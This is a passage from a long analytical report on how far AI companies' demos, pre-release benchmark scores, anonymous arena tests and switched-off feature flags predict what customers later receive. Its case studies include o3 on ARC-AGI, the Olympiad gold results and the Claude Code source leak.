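GPT-4o's image generation took longer to ship and drew less attention during the wait. OpenAI's launch page for the model included sample images with long passages of legible text, which image generators of the time usually garbled. The company gave no release date. The feature came out 316 days after the launch and could do what the samples had shown. It was so popular that OpenAI had to limit how many images people could make. Developers got access the following month.

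OpenAI's first clips from Sora, which generates video from a written description, correctly showed where the technology was heading but overstated what the first customers would get. The clips, released in February 2024, were up to a minute long. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also posted videos of scenes suggested by people on social media, which were better evidence than clips the company had selected entirely by itself. The version that subscribers received in December was faster, but its clips lasted 20 seconds at most, and users had a monthly allowance. Sora 2, which added sound, followed in September 2025.

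The two products without a general release had stalled for nearly opposite reasons, and an outsider could not have told from the length of the wait alone which one worked. Voice Engine could imitate a person's voice from a 15-second recording. OpenAI had developed it in late 2022 and was already using it for the preset voices in its products, but restricted voice copying to a few partners because of the risk of impersonation. Meta announced Behemoth while it was still training, alongside two smaller Llama 4 models that people could download immediately, and published favourable test scores for it. The Wall Street Journal reported the following month that Meta had postponed the release because its engineers were struggling to improve the model enough. Meta had, however, used Behemoth to help train one of the smaller models it released.

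### What a demonstration leaves out

A company that chooses its examples can make a weak system look strong. Suppose a system succeeds at a task 20% of the time and its maker records ten attempts. The chance of at least one success to show is

1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 89%.

Viewers who see only a successful clip cannot tell whether the system works every time. Patrick Cederberg, who used Sora before its release to work on the short film *Air Head*, guessed that his team had generated about 300 times as much footage as it used. The team also had to correct many shots by hand.

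Editing can also hide delays and human help. Google made its best-known Gemini video, from December 2023, by giving the model still images and written prompts and shortening the pauses, though the model seemed to be chatting about drawings and hand movements as they happened. Google removed the video from public listing after the National Advertising Division made inquiries, according to Loeb & Loeb. A live demonstration rules out most of these tricks. At one of Apple's 2024 briefings, Gruber asked whether the writing assistant gave the same answer every time, and Apple's presenter undid the change and ran it again. The wording was slightly different, which confirmed that the software was running live.

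Even an honest live demonstration includes too few attempts to reveal the failure rate. A system that fails on 14% of requests still has about a 5% chance of handling 20 in a row without an error, so a product could do that on stage and still annoy its users every day.

Tasks with several steps make this worse, because one mistake spoils the result. To answer the question about the flight, Siri has to find the right message, recognise which trip the user means, look up the flight and report the time correctly. If it gets each step right 95% of the time, and errors at each step are independent, the whole answer is right only

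0.95⁴ ≈ 81%

of the time. At 99% per step, the figure rises to 96%. Going from the first system to the second may take years of engineering, yet both would look the same in a one-minute video. Daring Fireball pointed out how much rides on the difference when somebody has promised to collect a parent from the airport.

Demonstrations also don't show how much a feature costs to run. A company can use as much computing power as it likes on a few clips, but subscription revenue has to cover the cost of every clip customers make. The limits on Sora's clip length and usage, and on GPT-4o's image generation, appeared only at release. A forecaster can partly correct for this by expecting the first public version to be smaller, slower or more tightly rationed than the one demonstrated.

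### How famous delays distort the picture

The seven cases in the table are a biased sample because delays get more news coverage than on-time releases. For example, OpenAI released the text version of GPT-4o on the day it was announced, and the prompt release got little attention. A fairer method is to list everything a company announced on one day and later check what happened to each item.

Apple's June 2024 press release announced about 22 features, counting closely related items as one. A year later, Apple (2025) listed 19 of them, or 86%, as already available. The three missing features were the personalised Siri ones. 9to5Mac's *Apple’s competitive edge in AI hinges on these three unreleased Siri features* had found a similar pattern in early 2025. It listed 13 Siri features, 10 of which Apple had released.

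These percentages are biased because they count every feature equally. The 10 finished Siri features included a glowing light around the edge of the screen and suggestions above the keyboard, while the three unfinished ones were the main reason to care about the upgrade. Counting only the important features would make Apple's record look far worse. A forecaster should consider each feature separately and treat ambitious ones as much less likely to arrive on time than the average suggests. Features that arrive on time can also work badly. Apple released its notification summaries on schedule, then suspended them for news apps in January 2025 after they produced false headlines.

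In mid-2024, 9to5Google's *What Gemini and Google AI features we’re waiting for* listed more than two dozen features that Google had announced but not yet released, along with any promised release dates. The list was made before the outcomes were known, so they could not have influenced which features it included. Spoken conversation with Gemini and customised versions of the chatbot, both announced in May 2024, reached subscribers that August. A camera mode for those conversations, promised for "later this year", slipped to spring 2025. A tool for answering questions about a user's photo library reached its first users in September 2024, but Google paused its wider rollout the next summer to improve its speed and quality. All four waits were far shorter than Siri's.

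Lists of unreleased features make companies look slower than they are. Suppose a company announces two features every month, one that takes a month to arrive and one that takes a year. At any time, about 12 slow features and one quick one are pending, so about 92% of the features on a list made that day would be slow, even though only half of the features the company announces are. Apple's press release avoids this problem because it includes the quick features too.

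### OpenAI's research intern

Companies also set dates for abilities rather than products. In a livestream on 28 October 2025, OpenAI said it was aiming for an intern-level AI research assistant by September 2026 and a full AI researcher by March 2028. The Information called the "very specific prediction" a notable moment of the event. TechRadar's *OpenAI says it has built an 'automated research intern'* quotes Altman's softer wording: "We think it is plausible".

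On 6 September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported that the company had met its first goal "according to our measurements". It defined a research intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The evidence came from how OpenAI's research staff used coding agents, programs that write and run software with some independence. By mid-August, agents were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work, and the median researcher was using more than $600 worth of computing a day at the prices customers pay. The number of experiments per researcher had reached a record, although OpenAI noted that its computing capacity had also grown a lot.

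Most of these figures measure how much the agents did rather than how well they did it. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* observed that the 3.1 figure measures the work OpenAI hands to agents and cannot show how many researchers the agents could replace. OpenAI also reported rising success rates, based on outcomes judged by an AI system and excluding unclear ones. Over the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours. The definition requires tasks lasting a few days, which are presumably harder to complete without help. High-level planning remained a tiny part of the agents' output.

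Reactions focused on OpenAI's assessment of its own work. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had met the goal by its own metrics. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) complained that the same company had set and defined the goal, measured its progress and announced the result. The definition is especially important here because people had understood the goal differently. Harvey (2025), in *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI’s Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028*, described the overall plan as AI that could handle entire research projects autonomously. Six months before the deadline, AI Productivity's *OpenAI's September 2026 Deadline for an AI Research Intern* predicted that the intern itself would run experiments autonomously and make small discoveries.

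OpenAI probably met its goal on time if an intern is an assistant that does defined tasks under a researcher's supervision, but the published evidence is not enough if an intern must work for days without help. OpenAI's definition is reasonable, since human interns also need supervision, but it would be more convincing if the company had published it with the original date. The word "plausible" is also a problem because it could mean a 30% chance or an 80% chance. A forecaster who said 80% deserves more credit for a success and more blame for a failure than one who said 30%.

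A prediction with a percentage and a deadline can still be ambiguous. *AI Behind Closed Doors* quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicting in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of "the code" within three to six months. The quoted words don't specify whether the prediction covers Anthropic's code or everyone's, or whether code that a person has to correct still counts.

To let outsiders score its goal, a company would need to specify the tasks and judges beforehand. OpenAI, for example, could have promised that by September 2026 one system would complete 70 of 100 research tasks chosen by outside scientists, each needing two to five days of skilled work, with at most one human correction per task. It still has time to specify tasks and judges for its March 2028 goal, which Fortune describes as a system that could set its own research questions.

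## Test scores from models the public could not use

Benchmarks are fixed sets of tasks with agreed scoring. They avoid part of the problem with OpenAI's research intern because somebody other than the developer usually writes the tasks. Companies often publish benchmark scores for a model months before they sell it. The scores are usually accurate, but the company may later sell a different version, or give customers much less computing power than it used in the test.

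| Unreleased model | Test | Published result | Related product at launch | Time until a public model matched the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o3 preview | ARC-AGI-1 (visual puzzles) | 75.7% and 87.5% | 41% and 53% | About 12 months for the higher score |
| OpenAI's o3 preview | FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | Over 25% | About 10% | About 8 months |
| Google's Olympiad version of Deep Think | International Mathematical Olympiad | 35 of 42 points | About 25 points | About 4 months |
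| An unnamed OpenAI model | Erdős's unit distance problem | Disproved the conjecture | No direct comparison | At most 3.5 months |

### o3 and the visual puzzles

OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024 and released it 117 days later. It was a reasoning model, which writes a long chain of thought before answering. The nonprofit ARC Prize tested the preview on ARC-AGI-1, a set of coloured-grid puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few examples of a grid before and after a change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Most people find this easy, but OpenAI's GPT-4o had scored only 5%.

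ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reported two scores for a preview of o3 on the same 100 unpublished puzzles. The model scored 75.7% with six attempts at each puzzle, using about 335,000 tokens (fragments of words) per puzzle, and 87.5% with 1,024 attempts, using 57 million. Both figures work out to roughly 56,000 tokens per attempt, so the extra tokens went to more attempts rather than longer ones.

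OpenAI did not explain how the system chose its final answer from so many attempts. One common method is to take the most frequent answer. If a model gets a puzzle right in 40% of its attempts and no single wrong answer turns up more than 10% of the time, the most common answer among a thousand attempts is almost certain to be right. This method doesn't help when the model keeps making the same mistake, which may be why an eighth of the puzzles remained unsolved.

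At a later OpenAI price of $80 per million tokens, the cheaper test cost about $26 a puzzle and the expensive one $4,560. The extra attempts in the expensive test cost about $38,000 for each additional puzzle the preview solved. ARC Prize had paid people roughly $5 a puzzle.

The version that OpenAI released in April 2025 did much worse. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports scores of 41% at the "low" reasoning setting and 53% at "medium". At medium it answered only 93 of the 100 puzzles, but solving the other seven would have raised its score only to 60%. At "high" it answered 37 and got 82% of those right, but ARC Prize rejected this as a score because the earliest answers tended to be for easier puzzles.

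The puzzles came from the same test set, so they don't explain the drop. OpenAI confirmed that the released o3 was a different model, adjusted for chat and other product uses and also able to read images. Customers couldn't buy as much computing per question as the preview had used. OpenAI had also trained the preview on 75% of ARC's public practice puzzles, but said it had not trained the released model on them directly.

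The score fell 34.5 points, from 87.5% for the preview to 53% for the released o3. Extra attempts account for 11.8 of those points, which is the difference between the preview's own two scores, because both came from the same model. The other 22.7 points reflect some mixture of the different model, the practice puzzles and the remaining difference in computing. Nobody published the tests that could separate these causes, such as the released o3 with 1,024 attempts or the preview without the practice puzzles.

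The preview was still a useful signal that public models would improve sharply at these puzzles in spring 2025, though a forecast of 87.5% would have been badly wrong. ARC Prize found that ordinary reasoning models tended to level off at around 30%, so even the weaker o3 was a large advance.

### The FrontierMath gap

FrontierMath is a collection of very hard mathematics problems that the research institute Epoch AI commissioned from mathematicians. When OpenAI announced o3, the best competing model solved about 2% of them. OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, said o3 could get "over 25%" in "aggressive test-time compute settings", according to BusinessGhana. Epoch published its own test of the released model on 18 April 2025, two days after launch, according to *OpenAI's o3* (Crouse, 2025). The model solved about 10% of the problems.

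OpenAI's December results had also included a lower score, close to what Epoch later found. The information customers needed was therefore available four months before the release, but the 25% score got most of the attention, even though Chen had mentioned the heavy computing in the same sentence as that score.

Epoch also noted that OpenAI had probably used an earlier set of 180 problems, whereas its own test used 290. This could explain some of the gap but probably not all of it. The released model's score of 10% on the larger set means 29 correct answers. If that set kept all the earlier problems, the model solved at most 29 of the original 180, or 16%, compared with OpenAI's 25%.

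Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explained that OpenAI had commissioned 300 of the test's problems, owned them, and could see the questions and solutions except for a set that Epoch held back. This access made the December score weaker evidence than a score on problems OpenAI had never seen, and Epoch had not made the arrangement clear enough at the time. The access does not show that OpenAI trained o3 on the answers, and extra computing is enough to explain much of the difference. GPT-5 reached about 25% in Epoch's own testing when it came out in August 2025.

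### Gold medals at the Mathematical Olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, uses new problems every year, so a model cannot have seen them in training. Contestants write full proofs for six problems over two sessions of four and a half hours each, and markers give each proof up to seven points. In July 2025, a gold medal required at least 35 of the 42 points.

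OpenAI and Google DeepMind both announced a score of 35. Each company's system fully solved the first five problems and earned nothing on the sixth, working in ordinary language and within the contest's time limits. Losing a single point would have turned gold into silver, so it mattered who marked the answers. OpenAI recruited three former medallists, who had to agree on every mark. The contest's official coordinators marked Google DeepMind's answers, which made its result somewhat more reliable.

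OpenAI said its system was an experimental model, separate from GPT-5, and that it would not release anything with the same mathematical ability for several months. *The Hidden AI Frontier*, by Acharya and Delaney, used the system as an example of a growing gap between what AI companies have and what the public can use. GPT-5 went on sale in early August and did not match the experimental model. Outsiders could therefore learn little about a company's most capable model from the launch of its newest product.

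Google promised to give its model to trusted testers before offering it to subscribers of its most expensive plan, Google AI Ultra. On 1 August, 11 days after announcing the gold medal, it released Gemini 2.5 Deep Think to those subscribers, who pay $250 a month. The released model was a faster variation of the Olympiad model, which could spend hours on a problem. In Google's own testing, the public version scored about 61% on the same Olympiad, or roughly 25 points, which is enough for a bronze medal. Google disclosed the difference and gave the gold-medal version to a small group of mathematicians, but customers who relied on the name "Deep Think" could easily have expected the stronger version.

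How long public models took to catch up depends on whether extra software counts. Within days of the contest, Yichen Huang and Lin Yang built a system around Gemini 2.5 Pro, a model already on sale. The system had the model write a proof, look for errors and try again, and it solved five of the six problems. Without this system, Gemini 2.5 Pro had earned only about 13 points in an outside test. The early version included hints for two problems, but a later one did without them. Much of the ability was therefore already available to a determined user, even if an ordinary customer typing in the problem would not have seen it.

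The public could use some later models more directly. The Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeekMath-V2, which solved five of the six problems, and published its weights in late November 2025, about four months after the contest. Google offered gold-level performance to Ultra subscribers in February 2026, almost seven months after its announcement. These later results are slightly weaker evidence, because the problems and their solutions had been online for months by then.

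### The model that disproved Erdős's conjecture

By 2026 companies were testing unreleased models on problems that nobody had solved. OpenAI (2026) announced on 20 May that an internal model had disproved a conjecture from 1946 by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Erdős had asked how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can lie exactly one unit apart. Points in a row give n − 1 such pairs, and a square grid gives about 2n. The best arrangement anyone had found gave roughly

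n^(1 + C/log log n),

where C is a constant. The exponent shrinks towards 1 as n grows, and Erdős conjectured that the same must be true of every arrangement. The model found arrangements with at least n^(1 + δ) pairs for infinitely many values of n, where δ is a fixed number above zero. The mathematician Will Sawin then showed that δ can be 0.014. That is small, but it never shrinks, so the new arrangements eventually beat the old ones by any factor one likes.

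OpenAI described the model as a general-purpose reasoning system, with no special training for mathematics or this problem. It produced the argument in one go, and people then used OpenAI's programming tool Codex to improve the explanation. Nine outside mathematicians checked the proof and wrote a companion paper. One of them, Tim Gowers, wrote that he would have recommended the proof to a leading journal "without any hesitation", according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*.

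The proof showed what the model could do at its best, but not how often it succeeded. OpenAI had tried the model on "a collection of Erdős problems" without saying how many. Google DeepMind gave more useful figures that same month, reporting that its best agent had solved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems (2.5%) at a cost of a few hundred dollars per problem.

Until then, unreleased models had not been obviously ahead of public ones on these problems. Thomas Bloom, the mathematician who maintains the main list of them, told Quanta he was surprised that most new AI results had come from hobbyists and undergraduates using public models. Two of these users, Kevin Barreto and Liam Price, solved one of the problems with GPT-5.2 Pro in January 2026. Price gave each proposed solution to a fresh copy of the chatbot and asked it to find mistakes. As with the Olympiad, patient users could get much more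 out of a public model than its first answer suggested.

### When the public got a comparable model

A public model probably matched the mathematical ability behind the May result within three and a half months. The earliest candidate is GPT-5.6 Sol, which was on sale by 1 August 2026. OpenAI timed a proof of the cycle double cover conjecture, a roughly 50-year-old problem about networks, to coincide with Sol's full public release. Scientific American's *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture* reported that the instructions let the model divide the work among up to 64 agents and told it to spend at least eight hours before giving up. OpenAI published the instructions, so customers could see how it got the result. But Sol may have been weaker at mathematics than the model behind the unit distance proof, because the cycle double cover proof was short and mostly combined known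 methods, while the unit distance proof used advanced ideas from a distant branch of mathematics.

The case for Astra is stronger. On 1 August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented results from "an internal version of Astra". They included a proof that non-sofic groups exist, which settled a central question in group theory, and solutions to three more Erdős problems. The model also wrote each proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that Bloom rated these results above the unit distance result. OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September. Hall (2026), in *OpenAI releasing major upgrade to ChatGPT and Codex with GPT-6 Astra*, reported that it was reaching Business customers and Pro subscribers the next day, 107 days after the May announcement.

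It is less clear whether Astra was the May model itself. A Chinese technology report, 新智元's *突发！OpenAI下一代AI攻克10项菲尔兹奖级难题* (2026), said it was, but OpenAI's August post called the earlier system only "an unreleased model". If they were the same, OpenAI held the model back for at least three and a half months after it could do research of this quality. If not, the public still got an equally capable model in that time. Testing the public Astra on the unit distance problem would no longer settle the question, because the solution is online.

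OpenAI estimated that the tokens needed to find all ten solutions would have cost about $2,000 at Sol's prices, or $200 each. Customers could probably afford similar work at that price, which had not been true of o3's best ARC score. However, Willison (2026) pointed out that OpenAI had not disclosed how many problems it had spent money on but failed to solve.

OpenAI gave a fuller account in October in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, which published hundreds of results from a newer internal model, the same one it used to solve the Navier–Stokes problem on the equations of fluid flow. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, counted results on 372 of the roughly 4,000 problems OpenAI had tried, or 9%. The model fully solved 63% of the 372, about 6% of everything it attempted, and solved special cases of another 27%. OpenAI withdrew three proofs within days and repaired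 14.

The average successful attempt used computing equivalent to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, which Leech and colleagues very roughly valued at $100 to $1,000. If failed attempts used as much, each result took OpenAI about 11 attempts and the equivalent of 32 hours, and cost perhaps $1,100 to $11,000. That is still cheap for mathematical research, but a customer who wanted one particular problem solved would have to expect failure.

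In October, a month after customers got Astra, OpenAI was again publishing mathematical results from a model they could not use. It said it was working to release the newer model but gave no date.

### Unnamed models on comparison sites

Some unreleased models are briefly available to anyone, but under false names. On LMArena, a public comparison site, a visitor types a question, sees answers from two unidentified models and votes for the better one. The site turns the votes into ratings. If one model's rating is d points higher than another's, it should win

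1/(1 + 10^(−d/400))

of their contests, so a lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the time. Developers use the site to try out models before launch.

These tests tend to come shortly before launch. A model called "gpt2-chatbot" appeared on the site at the end of April 2024, and OpenAI launched GPT-4o, the model behind it, about two weeks later. In April 2025 "Quasar Alpha" appeared on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models. It was an early version of GPT-4.1, which OpenAI launched 11 days later. Google's image editor "nano-banana" went from anonymous testing to launch in about two weeks that August. An impressive unnamed model is therefore good evidence that a release is close, and users can try it on their own questions instead of relying on the company's examples. But the method is less reliable than the famous cases suggest, because outsiders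 rarely learn the identity of test versions that a company abandons.

A test version of Llama 4 Maverick ranked much higher than the version Meta released. When Meta released the model's weights in April 2025, it advertised an LMArena rating of 1417, which put Maverick in second place. Meta disclosed in the small print that the rating belonged to an "experimental chat version", which it had tuned for conversation and which gave long, cheerful answers full of emoji. LMArena then tested the version people could download, and it came 32nd. LMArena said Meta should have made the difference clearer, and it changed its own rules.

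Companies can also improve their ratings by testing many versions and publishing only the best. Researchers led by Cohere, a competing AI developer, counted 27 private versions that Meta tested on LMArena before launching Llama 4. If all 27 were equally good and each rating had a typical random error of 10 points, the highest rating would be about 20 points too high on average. An error of that size would not move a model from 32nd to second, so the tuning for conversation was probably the main reason for Maverick's misleading rank.

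### Which scores are a good guide to the product

The best sign that a test score will apply to the public product is that the company will sell the same checkpoint that took the test. Outside testing is valuable, but it did not prevent the worst mistakes. ARC Prize ran the o3 preview test itself, and ordinary visitors cast the votes for Maverick. Both measurements were genuine, but customers never got either model. A forecaster should therefore look for the exact name of the tested version and for words such as "preview", "experimental" or "internal version". Scores from launch day are safer, though not final. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that its figures for older models may come from later versions than those tested at launch. OpenAI also corrected Astra's scores on a health test 19 days after release because it had set the test up wrongly.

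A stated cost is almost as useful, because forecasters can then discount scores that customers could not afford to reproduce. When two scores are published, the lower one is usually the better forecast of the score at launch. For o3, the lower score was nearly right on FrontierMath, but on ARC-AGI-1 even the cheaper preview score was more than 20 points too high. For research problems, the number of failed attempts matters as much as the cost of each attempt.

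Outside checking is most valuable where the developer could be wrong without knowing it. In October 2025, OpenAI executive Kevin Weil said that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems. According to SiliconANGLE, the model had found existing solutions that Bloom did not know about, and Weil deleted the claim. Only people who knew the literature could tell that the answers, though correct, were not new.

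Models can score higher on even a private test without gaining general ability. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) argues that models' knowledge of the style of ARC puzzles can now raise their scores on new ones. A test also can't show how much better the next unreleased model is once scores are near the maximum. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported such scores on two tests, with 98% on FrontierMath's hardest tier and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a newer test made of interactive environments.

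An expensive test score from an unreleased model is often a better guide to what customers will get later than to what they will get at launch. In December 2025, about a year after the o3 preview, GPT-5.2 Pro scored 90.5% on ARC-AGI-1 at $11.64 a puzzle. That was slightly above the preview's best score, at about 1/390 of the cost.

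## Finished but switched-off features in software code

Switched-off code shows that engineers have built part of a product, but it reveals much less about how well the model inside it works. The best-documented case is Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. On 31 March 2026, a packaging mistake exposed its source code, including features that customers could not use. Anthropic's later release notes show what became of many of those features.

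### How feature flags work

Feature flags are settings that turn code on or off. *Feature Toggle Dynamics in Large-Scale Systems* (Tërnava, 2026) explains that they let a company add unfinished work to its main program, try a feature on some users first, and turn off a faulty feature without releasing a new version.

Whether outsiders can find a switched-off feature depends on when the company sets its flag. The company sets a build-time flag when it turns source code into the program that customers download. In Claude Code's case, the build software then deletes all code behind a flag that is off, so customers cannot find it by inspecting their copy. Anthropic can build a fuller version for its own employees from the same source. With a remote flag, every customer receives the code, and the program checks with the company's servers whether to run it. The company can therefore turn a feature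 on for a small group of users without an update. On 6 November 2026 Anthropic (2026) added a setting that stops Claude Code from fetching its remote flags, leaving each at its built-in default.

A company can put both a build-time flag and a remote flag on one feature. A background assistant called KAIROS had both, and Claude Code would check the remote one at startup, according to *Kairos*, an unofficial guide to the code. Anthropic could have included KAIROS in the public program and still chosen who got it.

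### How long flags last

Tërnava traced the flags in two large open-source projects. Developers of Kubernetes, which runs applications across many computers, added 603 flags in eight and a half years and removed 448. Developers of GitLab, a platform for software teams, added 3,442 in five years and removed 3,038. Half of the Kubernetes flags lasted at least 734 days, compared with 185 days in GitLab. But new versions of Kubernetes come out less often, and in both projects a typical flag lasted about six releases.

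That pattern may not carry over to AI products. The exposed version of Claude Code, from 30 March 2026, was 2.1.88. By 3 December, Claude Code had reached version 2.1.335, according to Releasebot's *Claude Code Updates & Release Notes* (2026). Anthropic therefore went through about one version number a day, and at that rate six releases would take less than a week.

These figures also don't measure how many features companies abandon. Developers delete a flag both when they give up on a feature and when the feature succeeds and no longer needs a switch, and Tërnava did not separate the two cases. A flag that remains in the code may belong to a feature nobody is working on. One Kubernetes function, which shuts an idle application down completely, had been in the earliest test stage for more than six years. Other flags are meant to be permanent. Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's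 Chrome browser, has a list of flags that never expire.

Some teams force themselves to remove old flags with a "time bomb", which makes a test fail or stops the program from starting if a flag is still there after its expiry date. A developer quoted in *Software Development with Feature Toggles* (2019) called this "very extreme". Most teams are presumably less strict, so a list of their flags on any given day will include many slow and forgotten ones. Lists of pending features make companies look slow for the same reason, which is that the slowest items stay on the list longest.

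### What the packaging error exposed

Companies usually scramble and compress a program's code before publishing it. A source map is a debugging file that links the scrambled version back to the original. Anthropic accidentally included one in version 2.1.88 of Claude Code, published on 30 March, according to *Inside Claude Code*. Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* reported that the file pointed to an archive of nearly 2,000 files on Anthropic's cloud storage. Chaofan Shou, an intern at a blockchain startup, found it and posted the code on X. Anthropic withdrew the package, but people had already made more than 40,000 copies.

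Because this was the original source, it included features that the build software normally deletes from customers' copies. Outsiders rarely get to see those.

Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that "some internal source code" had leaked through human error in packaging and that no sensitive customer data was involved. Kilo's *Claude Code Source Leak* relayed a more technical explanation, that Bun, the software Anthropic used to build Claude Code, had a bug that could leave source maps in finished programs. Someone had reported the bug on 11 March. Both explanations could be right, since a person checking the package could have caught the source map.

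Axios also reported, citing an Anthropic spokesperson, that the code had dozens of flags for abilities that "appear fully built but haven't shipped". Axios gave three examples and noted that one of them, controlling Claude Code from a phone, was already available. Anthropic gave no release dates in the statements that Axios and Fortune quoted.

### Why one count was 44 and another 89

Kilo counted 44 "unreleased feature flags" but did not explain how it counted them. *The Unreleased Feature Pipeline*, a chapter in an online book about Claude Code, listed all 89 build-time flags that its analysis found. Many of these are not features in the ordinary sense. Two identify which version of a basic system library a computer has, and others turn on error logs or usage statistics. KAIROS alone has six flags.

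The list of 89 also includes features that customers already had, such as auto mode, in which a classifier lets the agent take safe actions without asking and blocks risky ones. Anthropic had released a preview of it the week before the leak. But the list leaves out remote flags, so it misses some switched-off features. The counts of 44 and 89 could both be correct if Kilo counted only flags for new abilities that a user would notice, but neither is the number of products Anthropic was about to launch.

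### What the main features were meant to do

KAIROS would have turned Claude Code from a tool that waits for instructions into an assistant that finds work for itself. It would wake up at intervals and check whether the user was looking at the terminal, the text window where programmers type commands. If not, it could continue with waiting tasks, report its progress in short messages and send notifications. It could also respond to events on GitHub, the site where many developers store code.

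A related function, autoDream, would merge duplicates and remove contradictions in the notes Claude Code keeps between sessions. Ultraplan would send demanding planning work to Anthropic's cloud computers. Voice mode would let users hold down the space bar to speak. Buddy was an on-screen companion that commented on the user's work.

### Judging how finished a feature is

A feature's name alone is the weakest evidence, because a developer can add one in seconds. Menu text or an icon shows that someone has considered what users would see. AutoDream was a little further along before the leak. The software company Tessl reported that some users of versions around 2.1.83 had found a switch for it in Claude Code's memory menu, although no command could start it.

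Code that performs the function and connects to the rest of the program is much better evidence. Safeguards are better still, because engineers seldom add them to a quick experiment. For example, the leaked code's feature for sharing notes within a team included a check to keep sensitive information out of the shared notes. The strongest sign in the code itself would be a full set of automated tests, which run a feature and confirm that it gives the right results. Companies usually leave these tests out of the software they ship, so people inspecting an app seldom see them.

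*The Unreleased Feature Pipeline* used a cruder measure, counting how often each flag appears in the code. It treated one or two mentions as a sign of a prototype or a simple switch, 10 to 29 as a sign of a fairly complete feature, and more than 100 as a sign of a feature built deeply into the program. In its list, 36 of the 89 flags appear only once or twice, although its summary gives the number as 42. The paper warned that a high count does not mean a release is near.

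### What became of the features

The table compares those counts with what Anthropic released.

| Feature | Mentions in the code | On 31 March 2026 | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| KAIROS | 154 | Switched off | No release under that name; shipped in other forms from April |
| Auto mode | 107 | In preview | Shipped; the default on most paid plans from 14 August |
| Voice input | 46 | Already available | Shipped before the leak |
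| Buddy | 15 | Switched off | Shipped within days, removed by 10 April |
| Ultraplan | 10 | Switched off | Shipped as an early preview in the week of 6 April |
| Push notifications | 4 | Switched off | Shipped 15 April |
| Summary of what happened while the user was away | 2 | Switched off | Shipped 14 April |
| autoDream | 1, for its trigger | Visible to some users, who could not start it | No release under that name in Anthropic's release notes or weekly highlights |

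The number of mentions was a poor guide to when a feature would be released. Two of the features with the fewest mentions reached customers about two weeks after the leak, while KAIROS, with the most, had not appeared under its own name eight months later. Small features need little code and touch few other parts of the program, so they are quick to finish. The count seems to measure a feature's size at least as much as its readiness.

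Analysts can easily mistake a released feature for a future one, as happened with voice input. Kilo and *Inside Claude Code* both listed it as unreleased, but Anthropic had extended it to 20 languages on 5 March, according to a Japanese copy of its release history, *Claude Code Changelog* (2026). The flag was still in the code, as flags often are after a release. Beside it was an apparently outdated comment in which a programmer described the speech service as available only in employees' versions.

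Ultraplan turned out much as analysts had described it. The preview that Anthropic (2026) highlighted in early April let users draft a plan in the cloud, comment on it on a web page, and then run it remotely or bring it back to their own computer.

Buddy appeared in version 2.1.89, and Anthropic removed it in 2.1.97. *Inside Claude Code* had guessed that the company wanted it to boost engagement. Claude Buddy Checker's *How to Keep Your Claude Buddy Forever* (2026), a fan site's guide, reports that Anthropic said it was a temporary April Fools' joke. So the analysts had worked out what Buddy did but not why it existed, and anyone who forecast a lasting product from the finished code would have been wrong within days.

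### The many replacements for KAIROS

Anthropic released parts of KAIROS separately. Anthropic's *Changelog* (2026) lists the release of the summary for returning users on 14 April and notifications the next day. A setting for the summary kept the flag's old name, "away summary", so the match between the flag and the released feature is unusually certain. That same week, Anthropic introduced Routines, which start an agent in the cloud on a schedule or after a GitHub event.

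Larger products followed. Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) date Claude Tag to 23 June, 84 days after the leak. It works inside Slack, a workplace chat service, where it follows conversations and can raise tasks without being asked, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic launches Claude Tag, an always-on AI teammate*. Claude Duet, the closest match to KAIROS, came on 21 October, 204 days after the leak. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Duet* (2026) describes it as an app that watches a user's connected services, sends a short briefing each morning and keeps working when the user steps away. Its release was still restricted, with a waitlist for US subscribers to two paid plans.

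The link between Duet and KAIROS is an inference from what they do. They differ in ways a reader of the leaked code could not have predicted. KAIROS was for programmers, while Anthropic aims Duet at professionals and small business owners. KAIROS would have gained more freedom to act when the user looked away, but Duet checks with the user before acting on their behalf. A reader would have been right to predict that Anthropic would sell a background assistant within a year, but wrong to predict that Claude Code users would soon get KAIROS.

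The record for autoDream is less clear. In May Anthropic previewed "Dreaming" for Managed Agents, its service for businesses that run agents. Claude Malaysia Community's *Live Community Pulse* (2026) described this as letting agents explore possible actions before choosing one, which is different from tidying notes. On 10 July Anthropic also changed the memory in its main Claude app, replacing a daily summary with separate entries that Claude updates during conversations. This addresses a similar problem, but not while the user is idle. Neither change is good evidence that autoDream shipped.

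It is also hard to prove that a feature is absent. Anthropic's weekly highlights leave out minor changes, and remote flags can give two people different features on the same version. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), an independent guide whose writers tested some functions directly in November, therefore limits each finding to one installation on one date.

Released features are easier to identify than abandoned ones, because abandoned features don't appear in the release notes. The table therefore can't be used to calculate a success rate for all 89 flags. The leak may also have changed Anthropic's plans, since competitors could read them.

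### Working code and an unreliable model

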